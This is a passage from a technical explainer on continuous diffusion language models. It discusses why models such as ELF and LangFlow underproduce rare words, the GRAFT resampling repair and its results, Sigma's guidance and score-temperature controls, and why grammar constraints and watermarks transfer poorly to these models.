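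Temperature has almost no effect on ELF because the program applies it only at the final readout, when nearly every word is already determined. Yang and Pan measured the effective number of candidates at each position, which is e to the power of the entropy. Two equally likely words count as 2 candidates, and a 99% to 1% split counts as 1.06. ELF's average at the final readout was only 1.02 to 1.05. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 at that step changed the share of rare words from 4.72% to 4.83%.

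Sampling tokens doesn't guarantee enough rare words either. LLaDA reached 11.2% when it filled blanks in random order at a temperature of 1, but only 7.2% when it filled in its most confident predictions first, and that text was very repetitive.

### Putting rare words back

GRAFT is also the name of Yang and Pan's repair, which needs no retraining. For ELF, it works as follows:

1. Start from noise and stop a fifth of the way to finished text.
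2. Call the output that gives word probabilities, and find the most probable rare word at each position.
3. Keep the positions where that word has a probability above 0.08 but is not the top choice. Select up to eight of them, starting with the highest probabilities.
4. Restart from the same noise with the selected rare words fixed in place.
5. Repeat until there have been four such rounds, then generate the whole text with all the chosen words fixed.

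Suppose that a fifth of the way through generation, the model gives "lose" a probability of 0.60 at one position and "concede" 0.15. GRAFT fixes that position as "concede", and the model generates the rest of the text around it. GRAFT can fix up to 32 words this way in a text of 1,024 tokens.

Many words consist of several tokens, so a fixed word can merge with a leftover piece of the word it replaced. Without safeguards, these merges raised the share of invented words from 2.35% to 4.14%. GRAFT therefore fixes only single-token words and makes the next token start a new word. It also accepts only words that appear in a separate collection of human text.

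The results below use a slightly different counting method, by which 11.88% of words in human text are rare and 1.14% are not in the dictionary.

| | Rare words before (%) | Rare words after (%) | Not in dictionary before (%) | Not in dictionary after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF, 105M | 5.01 | 9.76 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| ELF, 342M | 5.75 | 12.02 | 1.97 | 3.11 |
| ELF, 652M | 7.65 | 13.05 | 2.67 | 2.88 |
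| LangFlow | 9.16 | 12.23 | 3.28 | 3.79 |

LangFlow needed a gentler setting of at most two words per round because the standard one overshot to 14.81%. For the smallest ELF, fixing the model's top choices instead of rare words gave only 5.31%, so the restarts do not explain the improvement. Picking the best of four ordinary texts gave 5.97%.

Yang and Pan found that an earlier version of the repair took about 2.2 times as long as ordinary generation on the smallest ELF model. The larger models need about 3.4 times the usual number of steps.

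It is less clear that the text gets better. The MAUVE score, which measures likeness to human text, fell from 0.85 to 0.78 for the smallest ELF and from 0.93 to 0.80 for LangFlow. Yang and Pan claim only to have restored rare words, and they did not run a large comparison with human raters. The text still contains invented names, and GRAFT doesn't check whether the words it fixes make the text true.

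Versions that used less compute and no restarts failed. When Yang and Pan nudged ELF's vectors toward chosen words partway through generation, the later steps undid the change. Stronger interventions kept the words but damaged the text around them. So a user can't necessarily correct a word halfway through generation, even though a continuous model's vectors can move in any direction.

### Is averaging to blame?

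Yang and Pan attribute the missing words to averaging. When a rare word and a common word are both plausible, the model predicts an average of their vectors that lies closer to the common word, so it tends to output the common one. An autoregressive model samples one of the two, so it sometimes outputs the rare one.

But averaging can't be the whole cause. In *LangFlow*'s theory, a program that follows exact averages all the way from noise to text produces every text with the right probability. The average changes as the vector moves, so an early average doesn't determine the outcome.

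Suppose one position should hold a common word 90% of the time and a rare word 10% of the time, and their embeddings are −1 and 1. The starting noise is a single number from a bell curve. From any starting point, the first prediction is the average, −0.8. A program that takes one big step therefore always writes the common word. With very small steps, the highest 10% of starting numbers end at 1, as they should:

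| Number of steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the rare word appears | 0% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 10% |

Taking too few steps loses rare words, but in this example the loss roughly halves each time the number of steps doubles. Too few steps doesn't seem to be the main problem in LangFlow, where the share of rare words fell from 9.4% with 32 steps to 8.7% with 256.

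Self-conditioning is not the cause either, at least in the smallest ELF. When Yang and Pan varied its strength from zero to full, the share of rare words stayed between 4.3% and 4.9%. The final readout is also unlikely to be the cause. When they gave ELF the clean embeddings of human text, the readout recovered all but one of 124,212 tokens.

That leaves errors in the network's predictions. To look for them, Yang and Pan tested both of ELF's outputs on the same partly noised human text. Halfway from noise to text, the vector output got 21.9% of the moderately rare words wrong, and the word output got 7.3% wrong. For the most common words, the figures were 1.0% and 0.7%. However, ELF's mix of common and rare words is already fixed about a quarter of the way from noise to text. Even at 31%, the vector output was hardly less accurate than the word output, and in the two larger models it was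 more accurate.

They also found that rare words were lost more often when their strongest competitor had a higher probability. The vector output lost 7% of rare words where the competitor had the lowest probabilities and 92% where it had the highest. But a perfect model would show a similar pattern. If the competing common word has a probability of 0.8, it is the best single guess, even though a full run from noise should still produce the rare word some of the time.

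Other results suggest that drawing words during generation would not be enough. The MCB sampler draws a possible clean text at every step instead of using the average. Among LangFlow texts that passed a quality filter, MCB gave slightly fewer rare words than the ordinary sampler, 7.8% against 8.3%. Inserting randomly drawn words partway through ELF's generation was no better than inserting the most probable ones, except at settings that ruined the text.

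The most likely explanation is therefore that the networks underestimate rare words, and ELF's squared-error training may make this worse. LangFlow trains with cross-entropy and loses fewer rare words than the ELF model of the same size, but the two models differ in many other ways. Forcing rare words into a text, as GRAFT does, raises their number whatever caused the shortage, so GRAFT's success doesn't identify the cause.

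### Guidance and score temperature

Sigma's two main controls act on its predicted vectors. The first is classifier-free guidance, which works as in SED. The program compares predictions with and without the context (the prompt and all finished blocks) and multiplies the difference by a guidance scale, w. A w of 1 means no guidance. Sigma needs no special training for this, because the first block of a training sequence usually has no context. The program computes both predictions in one call, which takes less than 5% longer than computing one.

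The second control is score temperature, τ, which CDCD also used:

sharpened prediction = z/α + (prediction − z/α) / τ

Here z is the current noisy vector, and dividing it by α undoes the shrinking that came with the noise. If one number in z/α is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.8, a τ of 0.5 changes the prediction to 0.5 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.1. The new prediction is twice as far from z/α, so the vector moves toward it faster.

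Both controls have a large effect. Yang and colleagues tested them on a 3B version of Sigma without the embedding penalties, using 256 steps per block:

| Setting | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (w = 1, τ = 1) | 52.4 | 13.2 |
| Guidance of 2 | 77.1 | 32.6 |
| Best guidance, 9 or 10 depending on the test | 82.4 | 47.0 |
| Guidance of 2 and score temperature of 0.1 | 84.5 | 59.5 |

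Without these refinements, Sigma would have been far behind the masked model it roughly matches. Too much guidance also lowers performance. With 64 steps and a score temperature of 0.3, the HumanEval score peaked at 56.2% with a guidance of 4 and dropped to 31.2% with a guidance of 16.

Yang and colleagues also tried applying guidance to the logits, as discrete models do. With 256 steps and no score temperature, the best HumanEval score from this method was 29.7%, compared with 47.0% for guidance on the vectors. The continuous representation gives an advantage in this comparison, but on GSM8K with 64 steps the two methods were about equal.

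Score temperature also controls variety, much as ordinary temperature does. On MBPP, a τ of 0.1 was best when the 3B Sigma made one attempt at each problem. As the number of attempts rose to 256, the best τ rose to 0.4, then 0.7 and finally 1.0, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

Ordinary temperature also works on Sigma's logits. At temperature zero, each prediction becomes the embedding of a single word, which is close to what clamping did in Diffusion-LM. An observer could then read the predicted words at every step, although the noisy vectors would still carry other information forward. In one test on GSM8K with guidance, setting the temperature to zero lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 76.8%.

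The distilled versions of Sigma use neither guidance nor score temperature. Training has already built the effect of one fixed setting into them, so a user who chooses these faster versions can't adjust either control.

### Grammar, watermarks and confidence

Yang and Pan do not test grammar constraints, watermarks or calibrated confidence on ELF or LangFlow. *LangFlow* does not list any of the three among its contributions, and neither do Yang and colleagues for Sigma. The methods that work for masked models may not transfer easily, because they change token probabilities before sampling, and these continuous models pick their tokens only at the end.

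DINGO, for example, finds the most probable legal text from the probabilities at each position. It could run on the final distributions of any of the three models. But if those distributions are as one-sided as ELF's, every legal alternative to an illegal token may be very improbable, and the surrounding words will already fit the illegal one. Applying the rule at earlier steps would mean steering averages, which can't guarantee a legal result. Sigma has a simpler option in its autoregressive mode, where an ordinary parser should work as it does for any autoregressive model.

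A red-green watermark has a similar problem. Suppose a red word has a probability of 0.99 at the final readout and a green word has 0.01. Adding 4 to the green word's logit multiplies its odds by about 55, but the red word is still more probable, so a program that takes the most probable token would still write the red word. In ELF, at least 95% of positions have a top word with a probability above 0.99. A watermark would probably have to act on the earlier distributions, as GRAFT does.

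The same certainty makes ELF's final probabilities a poor measure of confidence, since they are close to 1 almost everywhere, even in invented names. A user could instead record the distributions that LangFlow and Sigma produce at earlier steps, when more is undecided. For LLaDA, probabilities recorded during generation helped in choosing which answers to check, but someone would have to test whether they also help with a continuous model.

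The only word-level control Yang and Pan tested was fixing chosen words, and the results varied by model. ELF accepts given words at any position and continued 16-token openings without trouble. LangFlow has no input for given words, so Yang and Pan inserted the words' embeddings at every step. This worked for a few scattered words, but when they fixed a 16-token opening, the text after it kept echoing it.
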